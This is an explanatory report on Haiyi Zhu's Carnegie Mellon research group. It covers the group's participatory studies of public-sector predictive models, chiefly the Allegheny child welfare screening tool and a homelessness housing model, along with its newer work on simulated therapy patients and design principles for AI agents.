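# Haiyi Zhu's research group and its influence on participatory and public-sector AI research

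## The group, its doctoral students and its collaborators

Haiyi Zhu is an associate professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she directs the Social AI Group. The group studies how people use and judge AI systems and how they can help design them. From about 2021 to 2024, much of its work was on public-sector AI, meaning AI or statistical prediction that government agencies use in decisions about residents.

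In most of these studies the AI is a predictive risk model, which uses past administrative records to score a person or family by the estimated chance of a future event, such as a child ending up in foster care. The group's main case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which since August 2016 has helped staff in the county around Pittsburgh decide which reports about children to investigate. Frontline workers, such as call screeners and caseworkers, deal with the cases directly. Affected people are those whom the decisions concern, such as investigated families or people seeking housing. Participatory design means designing a system together with frontline workers, affected people, or both.

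### From Wikipedia to public agencies

Zhu studied online communities before turning to public-sector AI. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Tsinghua University in 2009 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2015. During those years she published on leadership and peer feedback among Wikipedia's volunteer editors. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), she then taught at the University of Minnesota until September 2019, returned to Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor, and has had tenure since July 2025.

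The later work starts from a method she developed at Minnesota. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, objected to the usual way of building a decision algorithm, in which developers pick one thing to predict, train a model on historical data and apply it to new cases. A single target rarely covers everything that matters in a real decision, they argued, and a model that learns from past decisions may repeat past mistakes. Child protection hotlines were already among their examples. Their alternative has five steps:

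1. Find out what the people who will use the algorithm, or feel its effects, care about.
2. Choose algorithms and build prototypes with those values in view.
3. Work out how to test the prototypes in a way the community accepts.
4. Deploy them, collect feedback and revise.
5. Evaluate the result for acceptance and for its impact on the community, as well as for accuracy.

The method borrows from participatory design and from value-sensitive design, an older approach to building human values into technology. Zhu and colleagues conceded that it takes more time and effort than training a model on old data.

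They tried it on a modest problem, finding new members for WikiProjects, which are groups of Wikipedia editors who look after a topic together, such as military history or medicine. There had once been about 2,157 of these projects, but only 506 were active by July 2017. Before building an algorithm to suggest recruits, the team asked existing members what they wanted, and 59 people from 17 projects replied. Organisers preferred recruits with some experience, whereas Wikipedia as a whole badly needed to keep beginners. Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves, and one warned against a tool that would "coldly spam invites by algorithm". So the software only made recommendations, and it ranked beginners and more experienced newcomers separately so that the experienced ones would not crowd out the beginners.

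Over six months, 16 organisers from 18 projects received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. The simplest of the four algorithms, which counted a candidate's recent edits on the project's topic, did best: organisers rated its candidates 3.24 out of 5 on average and invited 47% of them, compared with 16% to 28% for the other three. These rates seem to cover only part of the recommendations. After the first batch, organisers pointed out that some candidates had a record of blocks or vandalism warnings, and the team added a filter. Experienced newcomers who received an organiser's invitation then did significantly more in the project than a baseline group. Zhu and colleagues list no such gain for beginners.

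This is fair evidence that the method can produce a tool volunteers like, but much weaker evidence about its use in government. The organisers had opted in and editors can ignore an unwelcome invitation, whereas a family under investigation cannot opt out.

A second Wikipedia study applied the method to a machine-learning system already in wide use. ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, predicts the quality of edits, and other software uses its scores to point reviewers towards probable vandalism. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES, including its creator, who was also a co-author. They found that the different groups shared five values, including that human judgement should remain the final authority, although they had expected the groups to want different things. The tensions were between these values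 rather than between the groups. Newcomers were hard to recruit for the interviews, which is a real gap because they are the people most likely to leave after an edit is wrongly rejected.

Smith and colleagues also had a public agency in mind. In St. Paul, Minnesota, the city, the county and the public schools had agreed to use pupils' information to predict juvenile delinquency, without consulting residents, and dropped the plan after an outcry. Part of the outcry was about bias against children of colour, and here the mathematics of fairness comes in. Computer scientists have proposed many definitions, of which Smith and colleagues name three:

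- Statistical parity holds when two groups receive a given decision at the same rate.
- Equalised opportunity holds when the model catches the same share of true cases in both groups.
- Calibration holds when a given score goes with the same actual frequency of the event in both groups.

These fairness criteria can conflict even when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose an agency assesses two groups of 100 families, and the event it wants to predict will happen to 20 families in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that predicts perfectly flags exactly those 30 families. It meets equalised opportunity, because it catches every true case in both groups, and it meets calibration, because a flag is equally reliable in both. But it fails statistical parity, because it flags 20% of one group and 10% of the other. To achieve parity, the agency would have to flag ten families wrongly or overlook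 ten true cases. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on how much one trusts the records. If the event is itself an agency's decision, such as removing a child, the gap between 20 and 10 may reflect how the agency treats the two groups.

An agency cannot choose a fairness measure by mathematics alone. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues asked people with a stake in child welfare which measure an agency should use, through a structured procedure called fairness elicitation. It was the group's first paper on a child welfare model.

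### The doctoral students

Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, who co-wrote that paper, were Zhu's doctoral students, and both still listed the University of Minnesota as their affiliation in 2021, more than a year after she had left. Zhu's latest list of her doctoral students, in *Contact*, has eleven people, nine of whom have graduated. Four of the eleven did most of the group's work on child welfare, homelessness services and the agencies responsible for them.

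Zhu and Steven Wu advised Cheng, who first studied how to explain decision algorithms to non-experts, in a 2019 paper. He then moved to child welfare, and he and Stapleton were joint first authors of a 2022 study of call screeners and racial disparities. He now works at Amazon.

Stapleton, also a student of Zhu and Wu, led the group's 2022 study of what people affected by child welfare agencies want from them, which considered alternatives to predictive models. His later work includes tools for online volunteers who encounter someone suicidal. He is an assistant professor at Vassar College in New York State.

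Anna Kawakami joined the group in 2021 as a student of Zhu and Kenneth Holstein. Her first papers there were about call screeners and the tool they used. By 2024 she was studying the more senior officials who decide whether an agency should build or buy such a tool. She is now a research scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency.

Tzu-Sheng Kuo, the fourth, is still a student, with Holstein and Zhu as advisers. He came from electrical engineering at Stanford and led the group's 2023 study of AI in homelessness services. Kuo says he aims to replace top-down AI development with a process that communities run themselves. Most of what he has built since the 2023 study, including the Wikipedia tool Wikibench, is for online communities.

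The students' research focus shifted as the co-adviser changed from Wu to Holstein. Wu's students started from fairness, which is largely a property of a model's outputs. Holstein's students have asked more about what the people around the model know that it doesn't capture, and who gets to decide on its use.

The other seven worked mostly on other topics. Bowen Yu, whom Zhu advised with Loren Terveen, was her co-author on both Wikipedia studies and is now at Meta. Zheng Yao, a student of Zhu and Robert Kraut, studied volunteer counsellors and gig workers and went to Google. Jane Hsieh, who also studied gig work, is a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon. Anna Fang, who studied online mental health communities, is an assistant professor at the University of Melbourne. Jordan Taylor, whose other adviser was Sarah Fox, studied queer communities and generative AI and is a postdoctoral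 researcher at the University of Michigan. Angela Chen worked on simulated therapy patients and is now an entrepreneur. Seyun Kim, still a student, works with Zhu and Motahhare Eslami on equity in public services and health.

Zhu's CV lists no postdoctoral researchers of her own. Hsieh's post is at the same university, but Zhu does not say in whose group. Hong Shen, a frequent co-author, could be mistaken for a member of the group, but she is an assistant research professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to her profile on SNU HCAI, a Seoul National University site on human-centred AI.

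### Holstein, Wu and Perer

Holstein, Wu and Adam Perer, all faculty colleagues of Zhu's at Carnegie Mellon, shaped the child welfare work. Her publication list includes fifteen refereed papers with Holstein, all from 2022 or later; eight with Wu, all from 2020 to 2022; and four with Perer.

Holstein runs his own laboratory, the CoALA Lab. His Carnegie Mellon University staff profile, *Ken Holstein*, lists his field as AI-augmented work and the design and evaluation of AI for real-world use. This focus appears in the joint papers as an interest in how workers make decisions with a model. He also leads grants on which Zhu is a co-investigator, including $350,193 from the accounting firm PwC for work on the earliest stages of AI projects and $275,000 from Northwestern University for work on AI-assisted decisions in social settings.

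Wu contributed technical expertise in algorithmic fairness. He led the largest grant in this area, $1,037,000 for 2020 to 2022 from a joint programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon, with Zhu, Alexandra Chouldechova and Min Kyung Lee as co-investigators. He was also a co-investigator on several of Zhu's NSF awards. One of these, for $516,000, seems to match an abstract on the grants database Grantome that describes a plan to turn value-sensitive algorithm design into a general method.

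Perer, who works on data visualisation, had a narrower part. His first paper with Zhu, in 2020, tested ways of showing the public how often a model is right and wrong. Their other three papers are the 2022 studies of child welfare workers and their tool, one of which tested new interface designs with the workers. Wu and Holstein co-wrote Stapleton's study with affected people, but Perer did not.

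### Present direction

Zhu reports $12.8 million in research funding in her 2026 CV. This total counts every award in full, including those led by other people. The awards she leads come to about $4.8 million. Nearly half of the total is $6 million from Teleperformance, a company that runs customer service for other firms, for a joint research centre with Carnegie Mellon from January 2026 to January 2029. Kraut is the centre's director and Zhu is co-director. The next largest current award is $1,177,543 from the National Institute of Mental Health for training mental health supporters with simulated patients.

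Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow*, an advertisement for a two-year post with Zhu among the possible mentors, describes two projects that use conversational agents to let people rehearse difficult conversations. One is for supporters on the online platform 7 Cups, and the other is for Teleperformance's customer service staff.

*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), by Chen, Zhu and others, gives the fullest picture of how such an agent works. A real patient opens up when a therapist earns it, and the team wanted a simulated one to do the same. After each remark by the trainee, a language model scores it from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy (*i*, *e* and *r*) and on exploration (*x*), meaning open questions that invite the patient to say more. The scores feed a running total *D*:

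new *D* = old *D* + 0.2 × (0.15 + *i* + *e* + *r* + 3*x* + a little random noise)

The weights approximate a statistical model of about 2,000 hours of real therapy transcripts. The patient stays guarded below a score of 4.5, shares specific personal matters once the score reaches 4.5, and may bring up the most sensitive ones once it reaches 10. A trainee who shows no skill would need about 150 turns to reach the first threshold, while a skilled trainee would need six to eight.

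Thirteen licensed practitioners and seven students held 80 conversations with two characters, each in an adaptive version and in a static version that ran on a prompt alone. The adaptive patient disclosed more as the session went on, while the static patient's level of disclosure stayed flat. Part of this difference follows from the set-up, because the static patient had her most sensitive topics available from the first turn. The same language model also generated the patient's replies, scored the trainee and rated how much the patient had disclosed. Exploration accounted for nearly all of the change, which is less surprising given that it carries three times the weight of each empathy score. The experiment did not test whether practice with the patient makes anyone a better therapist.

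The other new line of work concerns AI agents, systems that act over many steps with some independence. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge agents by how they deal with people as well as by what they can do alone. They drew 14 principles from 106 papers. One is that users and agents should be able to negotiate who is in control as a task proceeds. Another is that consistency matters more than accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. They then used the principles to assess nine existing agents. They found the papers by searching one database for a few words in titles, so the list reasonably summarizes the work of one research community but not everything known on the subject. They say the list covers fields including negotiation, education and health, but they do not mention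 public services.

Public-sector AI is now a smaller part of the group's programme. Zhu's CV lists four refereed papers from 2024 with the public sector in their titles, and none since. On her home page, she asks prospective doctoral students for 2027 to read three papers, two about psychotherapy and the third the one on agents. She still put child welfare and human services first among the fields that interested her in an interview with CMU UXA, a Carnegie Mellon user-experience group, some time after a local award in late 2024.

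The group's older public-sector work continues. In 2025 Kawakami, Zhu and Holstein wrote a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, on helping state and local governments buy and use AI. Kawakami also lists a 2026 paper with both advisers, under review when she listed it, on letting the people affected by an AI system help decide how to measure it. But Kawakami has since left for NIST and Stapleton has left for Vassar, so Kuo is the only one still in the group of the four students who carried out the public-sector work.

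## Case records and observation of a child welfare tool in use

Allegheny County gave outside researchers its case records and access to its offices, which public agencies rarely do. Zhu's group used the records to compare the scores of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) with workers' decisions, then sat beside the workers to find out why the two differed.

### How the tool worked

When someone reports a concern about a child to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to screen the report in for investigation or screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool matters only for reports of neglect and other concerns short of abuse, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse.

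The first version of the tool, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if the county screened the report in. The inputs came from county records, including earlier child welfare cases, criminal records, public mental health treatment and welfare benefits, and did not include race.

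Each model gave every child in a report a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and workers saw only the highest score across all children and models. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two children in one report. The first scores 1 for risk of a new report and 15 for risk of foster care, the second scores 10 and 3, and the screen shows 15.

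The tool displayed scores of 15 or more as high risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 1 to 9 as low. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the screen displayed a notice that staff had to screen the report in, although a supervisor could override this by recording a reason. This "mandatory" label covered 29% of the children in the records, and supervisors overrode it for 21% of those. The second version, still in use in early 2022, no longer predicted new reports, dropped the welfare data and added birth records.

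### The scores and the decisions

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions workers made between August 2016 and May 2018, when they could see the tool's score, with a hypothetical policy of screening in every report that scored 15 or more. The comparison covered 26,123 entries for Black children and 21,623 for white children. Each entry is one child in one report, so a child reported three times counts three times.

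The automatic policy would have screened in 71% of the Black entries (18,536) and 51% of the white ones (11,013). Workers screened in 62% (16,133) and 53% (11,420). The gap would have been 20 percentage points with the tool alone, compared with 9 for the workers.

Workers screened out 22.3% of all Black entries against the tool's recommendation and screened in 13.1% against it, which lowered the screen-in rate for Black children by 9.2 points. For white children, they screened out 17.6% and screened in 19.5% against the recommendation, which raised the rate by 1.9 points. (The paper gives the 19.5% figure as 29.5%, which does not fit its own counts.) Together these changes account for the 11-point difference between the racial gap in the tool's recommendations and the gap in workers' decisions.

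In April 2022, shortly before the team was due to present the paper, county employees told them that the data had problems, including records that sometimes gave a single child several identification numbers. The county sent a new dataset on 27 April, and two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The number of entries, including those for children of other races, fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

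| Share screened in | Black children | White children | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 |
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |
| Original data: workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Corrected data: workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 8 |
| Corrected data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 18 |
| Corrected data: workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7 |

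The main result held in the corrected data, but a second result, on whether the tool alone was more accurate than the workers, did not. The tool was more accurate in the original data, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but less accurate in the corrected data, at 48.4% against 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

### How far to trust the comparison

The county never had an automatic policy, so Cheng and colleagues had to choose a cut-off score for one, and the size of the racial gap depends on that choice. They chose 15, which gives the second-largest gap of the cut-offs from 10 to 20. They chose it because the "high risk" label started there and because the policy would then have led to about as many investigations as actually took place. The second reason no longer holds in the corrected data, where the policy would have screened in about 59% of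 Black and white entries combined, while workers screened in about 47%.

A different cut-off would not have reversed the result. In the corrected data, screening in every score of 10 or more would have covered 90% of Black entries and 76% of white ones, a gap of 14 points. Screening in only the "mandatory" reports would have covered 32.5% and 20.8%, a gap of about 12 points. Both are well above the 7-point gap in the workers' decisions.

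A software fault is a bigger problem for the claim that workers corrected the tool. The fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers often saw the wrong score. The team used scores that the county had recomputed afterwards. This makes sense for estimating what a working tool would have done, but some apparent disagreement may really have been a worker going along with a wrong score. Cheng and colleagues say the scores in their data match what workers saw after December 2017. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, say the fault lasted until February 2019, after the whole period of the comparison. (This is Lingwei Cheng, not Zhu's student Hao-Fei Cheng.)

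They found that the wrong scores tended to be too low. They also found that workers screened in Black and white children with the same score at different rates, which they attributed to the fault behind the wrong scores and to other features of the cases. The fault may therefore account for part of the 11 points that Zhu's group credited to workers' judgement.

The accuracy figures have a deeper weakness, because nobody knows what would have happened to a child under the opposite decision. The researchers counted a decision to screen in as correct if the child was placed in foster care within two years or reported again within two months. But only the agency can place a child in foster care, and an investigation makes placement more likely. If workers screened out a child whom the tool would have screened in, the record doesn't show whether an investigation would have led to a placement.

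A smaller racial gap brings the decisions closer to statistical parity but doesn't necessarily make them fairer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they did not test whether workers removed justified or unjustified differences. The records establish that the tool's scores were more unequal than the decisions people made with them, but are much weaker evidence that the decisions were better.

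### Why the gap could still fall after the tool arrived

The county had reached a more favourable conclusion, crediting the tool with narrowing the gap in investigations between Black and white children. An evaluation it commissioned, published in 2019, found that the gap had fallen from 9 points before the tool to 7 after it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a co-author's post on the blog of GroupLens, a University of Minnesota research lab, reports these figures.

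The county's result is compatible with what Zhu's group found, because the county compared workers with the tool to workers without it, while the group compared workers with the tool to the tool alone. If workers had ignored the tool, the gap would have stayed roughly the same, however unequal the scores. The corrected figures, 8 points before and 7 after, are close to that. Alternatively, the tool may have helped, for instance by making workers think about their own biases.

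The records are not enough to settle the question, because the county introduced the tool for all its screening decisions at once, which left no comparison group, and changes to the state's child protection law had taken effect only 19 months earlier.

### A randomised experiment in Colorado

Allegheny County did not run a randomized trial of its tool, but two economists have since run one in a large Colorado county that used a similar tool from the same developers (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*). Like Allegheny's, the tool gave scores from 1 to 20, based on a child's chance of going into foster care within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the economists randomly assigned households to two groups, and workers could see the scores for only one of them. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

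Workers looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. But children in the group with scores had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from an average of about 0.17 per child, though this narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no significant change in later reports or foster care placements, the two outcomes the first Allegheny tool predicted.

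The results on race are promising but rest on few cases. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child of below-median risk than another child of similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. Only 170 of the children were Black, and the smallest groups in this comparison had about 23 children.

Letting the tool decide alone would have been neither legal nor practical, so the experiment had no such group. Grimon and Mills instead estimated indirectly how the tool would have done alone, and concluded that workers using it probably did better on both child safety and equity. This is consistent with what Zhu's group concluded about automation, but it also suggests that a score can improve workers' decisions, which the Allegheny records could not show.

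The Colorado county used its tool quite differently. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided unanimously. They knew what information went into the score, and their training included examples of when not to follow it. No score made an investigation mandatory. The trial was part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's designers, though the economists registered their plan in advance and measured harm with hospital records the developers did not have. The trial is good evidence for the Colorado county's way of using a score, but weaker evidence for Allegheny's.

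### At the call screeners' desks

Zhu's group visited the Allegheny office twice in July 2021 to conduct contextual inquiry, watching people do their normal work and asking them about it on the spot. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers observed all but two of the supervisors at work. They watched 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and 14 decisions by supervisors. The 2022 study of racial disparities draws on the same visits, so the two papers are not independent evidence about the workers.

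Kawakami and colleagues identified four influences on how much workers relied on the score: what they knew about a case that the model did not capture, what they believed about how the tool worked, pressure from their organisation, and the difference between what the tool predicted and what they thought they had to decide.

Workers' knowledge of the case was the influence most likely to improve decisions. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score, but a screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognise the pattern. In one case, workers overrode a score that counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Cheng and colleagues describe a family that scored 20 because of its long history with public services, although the child was already in custody and the caseworker saw no use in investigating.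 Workers thought the tool scored families with such histories too high, and Black families more often have them. By discounting that history, workers could narrow the racial gap, a result one supervisor called "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers, however, said they did consider a family's race, to allow for bias in who gets reported.

Workers knew little about the tool. The county publishes detailed documentation, but it deliberately told its own staff little, for fear that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Workers taught themselves by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They got a good deal right, such as that repeated reports raise the score. But some still thought welfare benefits counted, years after the second version had dropped them, and they believed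 that more people in a report meant a higher score, when additional children lower it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason. The secrecy also did not fully prevent gaming. One worker avoided entering too many types of allegation when they might raise the score unfairly.

Pressure from management makes the evidence that workers correct the tool less reassuring. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some workers said they followed scores they thought were wrong so as not to stand out. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level. Workers also said that when they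 reported a doubtful score, they usually received an explanation of why it was right. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less than they once had. If they were right, the 2016 to 2018 records may overstate how much workers corrected the tool in later years.

The last influence was a disagreement about the purpose of screening. Workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted risk over the next two years. Its designers had intended this difference to make staff think about long-term risk, but no one had clearly explained how to combine the two. Some workers rejected the idea altogether. Others found the score useful when they were undecided, or thought it could offset their own biases, for instance about a dirty house.

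Many workers wanted to see which factors contributed to a score, or to test how the score would change without one of them. In a follow-up paper, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed workers design concepts for new interfaces. In discussing them, workers also objected to judging a family by what had happened in similar past cases, a more basic concern that a better display would not address.

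Kawakami, Taylor, Zhu, Holstein and another colleague later generalized from such problems in *AI Failure Loops in Feminized Labor* (2024). The paper is about occupations whose skills society undervalues, many of them done mostly by women. It argues that developers misjudge how much of this work they can automate, so they build tools that bring little benefit. The failed tools then make the workers' expertise even less visible, and the next developers repeat the mistake. *AI Failure Loops in devalued work* (Kawakami, 2026) uses the broader term "devalued work" and gives school teaching, social work and home health care as examples.

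Allegheny fits part of this loop, since staff had specific objections to the score and the replies they got mostly defended it. The argument rests on a reading of earlier research rather than a new test, and the Colorado results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of it, because a simple score seems to have helped there even though social work is presumably undervalued there too. The loop is more convincing as a warning about tools that developers build without understanding the work than as a prediction that AI will fail in these jobs.

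### The public response

The Associated Press reported the group's findings on racial disparities in April 2022. County officials replied that the research was hypothetical and that workers could always override the tool. Both points are true, and the paper itself presents the automatic policy as hypothetical, but the officials did not address what workers had said about the pressure not to override.

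Weeks later, in June 2022, NPR reported that Oregon was dropping its own AI tool for child abuse cases. Grimon and Mills cite the report as an example of states holding back because of concerns about built-in bias. This does not show that the Pittsburgh research influenced Oregon's decision. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting harms before AI development begins, cites a 2023 Associated Press story reporting that the Justice Department was looking into the Allegheny tool.

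## Interviews and workshops with affected people and officials

Zhu's group asked affected people, including families, and frontline workers what they would consider fair and whether they wanted a risk score at all. Agencies cannot learn this from records of past decisions. The group later asked officials what keeps agencies from asking these questions themselves.

### What makes a prediction fair

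In 2021 Cheng and colleagues interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had already worked as social workers. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants looked through artificial cases modelled on Allegheny County's records, each with a prediction of high or low risk, and said aloud what they were thinking. The software had three views:

- The case-by-case view put two children side by side. Participants said whether the model should treat them alike and, if not, which child should come first.
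- The similarity view plotted all the other cases by how closely they resembled a chosen one.
- The group view compared the model's results for groups that the participant picked, such as infants and adolescents.

The similarity view deals with a gap in the theory of individual fairness, which holds that a model should treat similar people similarly but leaves open what counts as similar. Participants gave each feature of a case a weight, *w*, and the software calculated the distance between two cases, *p* and *q*:

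distance = √[*w*₁(*q*₁ − *p*₁)² + *w*₂(*q*₂ − *p*₂)² + …]

If a participant gave race a weight of zero, two cases that differed only in race would be at distance zero.

The interviewers also asked about three measures of fairness between groups. Statistical parity means that the model predicts high risk at the same rate in each group. Unawareness means that it ignores a characteristic such as race. Equalised odds means that it makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates in each group. For example, if it wrongly flags a tenth of low-risk infants, it must also wrongly flag a tenth of low-risk adolescents, and it must miss the same share of high-risk children in both age groups.

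Participants considered each measure for five characteristics. For three of these characteristics, the table shows how many participants, out of 12, said a fair model should meet the measure. It also shows the overall share of support.

| Characteristic | Unawareness | Statistical parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Child's gender | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Family's race | 6 | 6 | 8 |
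| All five characteristics | 42% | 43% | 67% |

Few participants wanted to leave age out of the model, because a child too young to talk cannot report abuse. Some feared that including race would build racism into the model, while others thought race had to be included to correct for racism. Several people rejected statistical parity, either because the true risk might differ between groups or because they thought parity was a good goal but a bad rule. Participants liked equal error rates, but generally not if achieving them meant making the model worse for one group.

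These counts are less informative than they look because participants understood the questions differently. Some thought the interviewer was asking whether parity was enough to make a model fair, others whether it was necessary, and others whether models should be forced to meet it. Someone could therefore answer no even if they would have welcomed parity as an outcome.

Participants also compared 14 fixed pairs of cases without seeing the predictions. They all agreed on only one pair, where one allegation was more serious. When two children differed only in age, six participants put the younger one first and five wanted equal priority. A developer training a model on such answers would need a way to settle disagreements. Cheng and colleagues suggest voting or discussion but tried neither.

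The even split on race matters because the group later compared the Allegheny tool with the workers who used it on racial parity, which half of these participants would not have required. Equalised odds, the most popular measure, is hard to check in child welfare because records do not show which children were truly at high risk.

For ethical reasons, the team did not interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny's child welfare system. None of the four parents who took part described themselves as Black, although the treatment of Black families is central to the dispute over the tool.

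### Whether to predict at all

In the fairness interviews, the team started from a model and asked how it should behave. Participants could say they disliked algorithms, but the team treated this as feedback for retraining the model. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive risk models at all.

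The researchers worked independently of any agency and held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen participants were parents with experience of the child welfare system, and 20 had worked for a child welfare agency or studied child social work, with some belonging to both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion and 20 minutes in which participants wrote down ideas for changing the models or the system. Two of the three discussion questions were about an ideal system for protecting children and did not mention models.

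Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many expected the models to bring more families, especially poor and Black families, under investigation without giving them more support. One mother said parents already had to fight the agency and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Workers feared blame if they overrode a score and a child then died.

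Participants suggested other uses for the data. The director of a private agency argued that six past cases on a family's record meant the system had failed to help that family six times, so agencies should use such records to assess themselves. Others suggested software that would tell teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse when a report was unnecessary and where else a family could get help. Some wanted to use models to direct money or childcare to families, but others warned that parents would avoid asking for help if doing so brought them to the agency's attention.

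Many of the proposals needed little or no technology. They included better training, smaller caseloads, team decisions, changes to reporting laws, and giving families the money that agencies spend on models. Allegheny County, for example, had paid the developers of its model more than $1 million. Some participants preferred the older paper checklists, but workers replied that colleagues often filled these in to get the answer they wanted. Participants were divided, sometimes unexpectedly, over abolishing the child welfare system. Two workers would have abolished it but kept the models, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the models.

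Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use predictive models in child welfare at all, which goes further than their evidence. Workshops can show what harms people fear from a model, but not whether those harms occur. The later Colorado trial is evidence against some of these fears, because showing workers a score reduced some hospital visits without increasing investigations overall. Workers in the trial made decisions in teams, as some workshop participants had recommended, so agencies can combine a model with a low-tech reform. The trial is not evidence against the objections that a risk score stigmatises a family or that the money should have gone to families.

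It is also unclear how much of the hostility came from the broader question and how much from the choice of participants. About a third of them came through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the system may have been more willing to take part, and that they recruited few people who had grown up in foster care. Some participants also distrusted the researchers, and one suspected that the models' inventors were running the study to prepare for objections.

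### Comic strips about a housing algorithm

People who can reject a system outright may know little about how it works. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to discuss both a system's purpose and its technical details with people who might not read well. The researchers studied a model that ranks homeless people for scarce housing. They use a pseudonym for the model, but the official reports they cite about it are from Allegheny County.

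The model uses county records to predict three outcomes within a year if a person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, at least one publicly funded stay in a psychiatric hospital, and at least one jail booking. It combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10 that determines which waiting list the person joins. The county had reason to replace its old questionnaire, which asked people about matters such as exchanging sex for money. Staff still use a revised questionnaire when someone has less than 90 days of records or the score seems wrong.

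The team drew eight comic strips, one for each stage of building and running the model:

1. deciding what problem to solve
2. defining the model's task
3. choosing data
4. choosing what to predict
5. training
6. testing
7. deployment
8. collecting feedback

Each strip had a few panels that set up a decision, followed by a blank panel for the participant to say what to do. The researcher then shared some anonymous answers from other participants, and finally revealed what the county had done. The researchers showed the strip for the first stage last and left its final panel open. Sessions were one-to-one, so a homeless person could disagree with a county worker's idea without facing the worker. The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff members from non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless.

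Some participants objected to ranking people at all, because they thought everyone had a right to housing. Others accepted that the county had to choose but thought it was measuring the wrong things. It measured hospital stays and jail bookings, which cost public agencies money, and a formerly homeless participant said the model seemed to favour "people that are causing problems for others in society" over those who suffer quietly.

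Participants also explained how the records could mislead. Some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Someone who stops going may have moved into a tent and become sicker, yet the drop in visits would look like improvement. Free clinics may keep no records that the county can use, and people who have had bad experiences in hospitals stay away. One woman said staff had assumed she wanted opioids when she had cancer. A worker said the county had since become better at finding people on the street, so the model had been trained on a different population from the one it was now ranking.

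County workers reported problems similar to those of the call screeners. The developers did not want them to know how the model calculated scores, and managers discouraged them from using the questionnaire to bypass a score. One worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3.

These criticisms are specific enough for a developer to check. They are good evidence that people without technical training had useful things to say about the model, though county workers said the opposite view was common within the county. But Kuo and colleagues did not compare the comics with ordinary interviews, so it is unclear how much the drawings added. They also recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers, which was considerate but probably missed many people who avoid services. Participants thought the model missed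 these people too.

After the sessions, some service providers contacted the county to try to improve the system, and one participant planned to update her medical records to improve her chances of housing. Kuo and colleagues concede that developers who have already spent heavily on a system may accept only small changes, and they recommend using the comics before developers start building.

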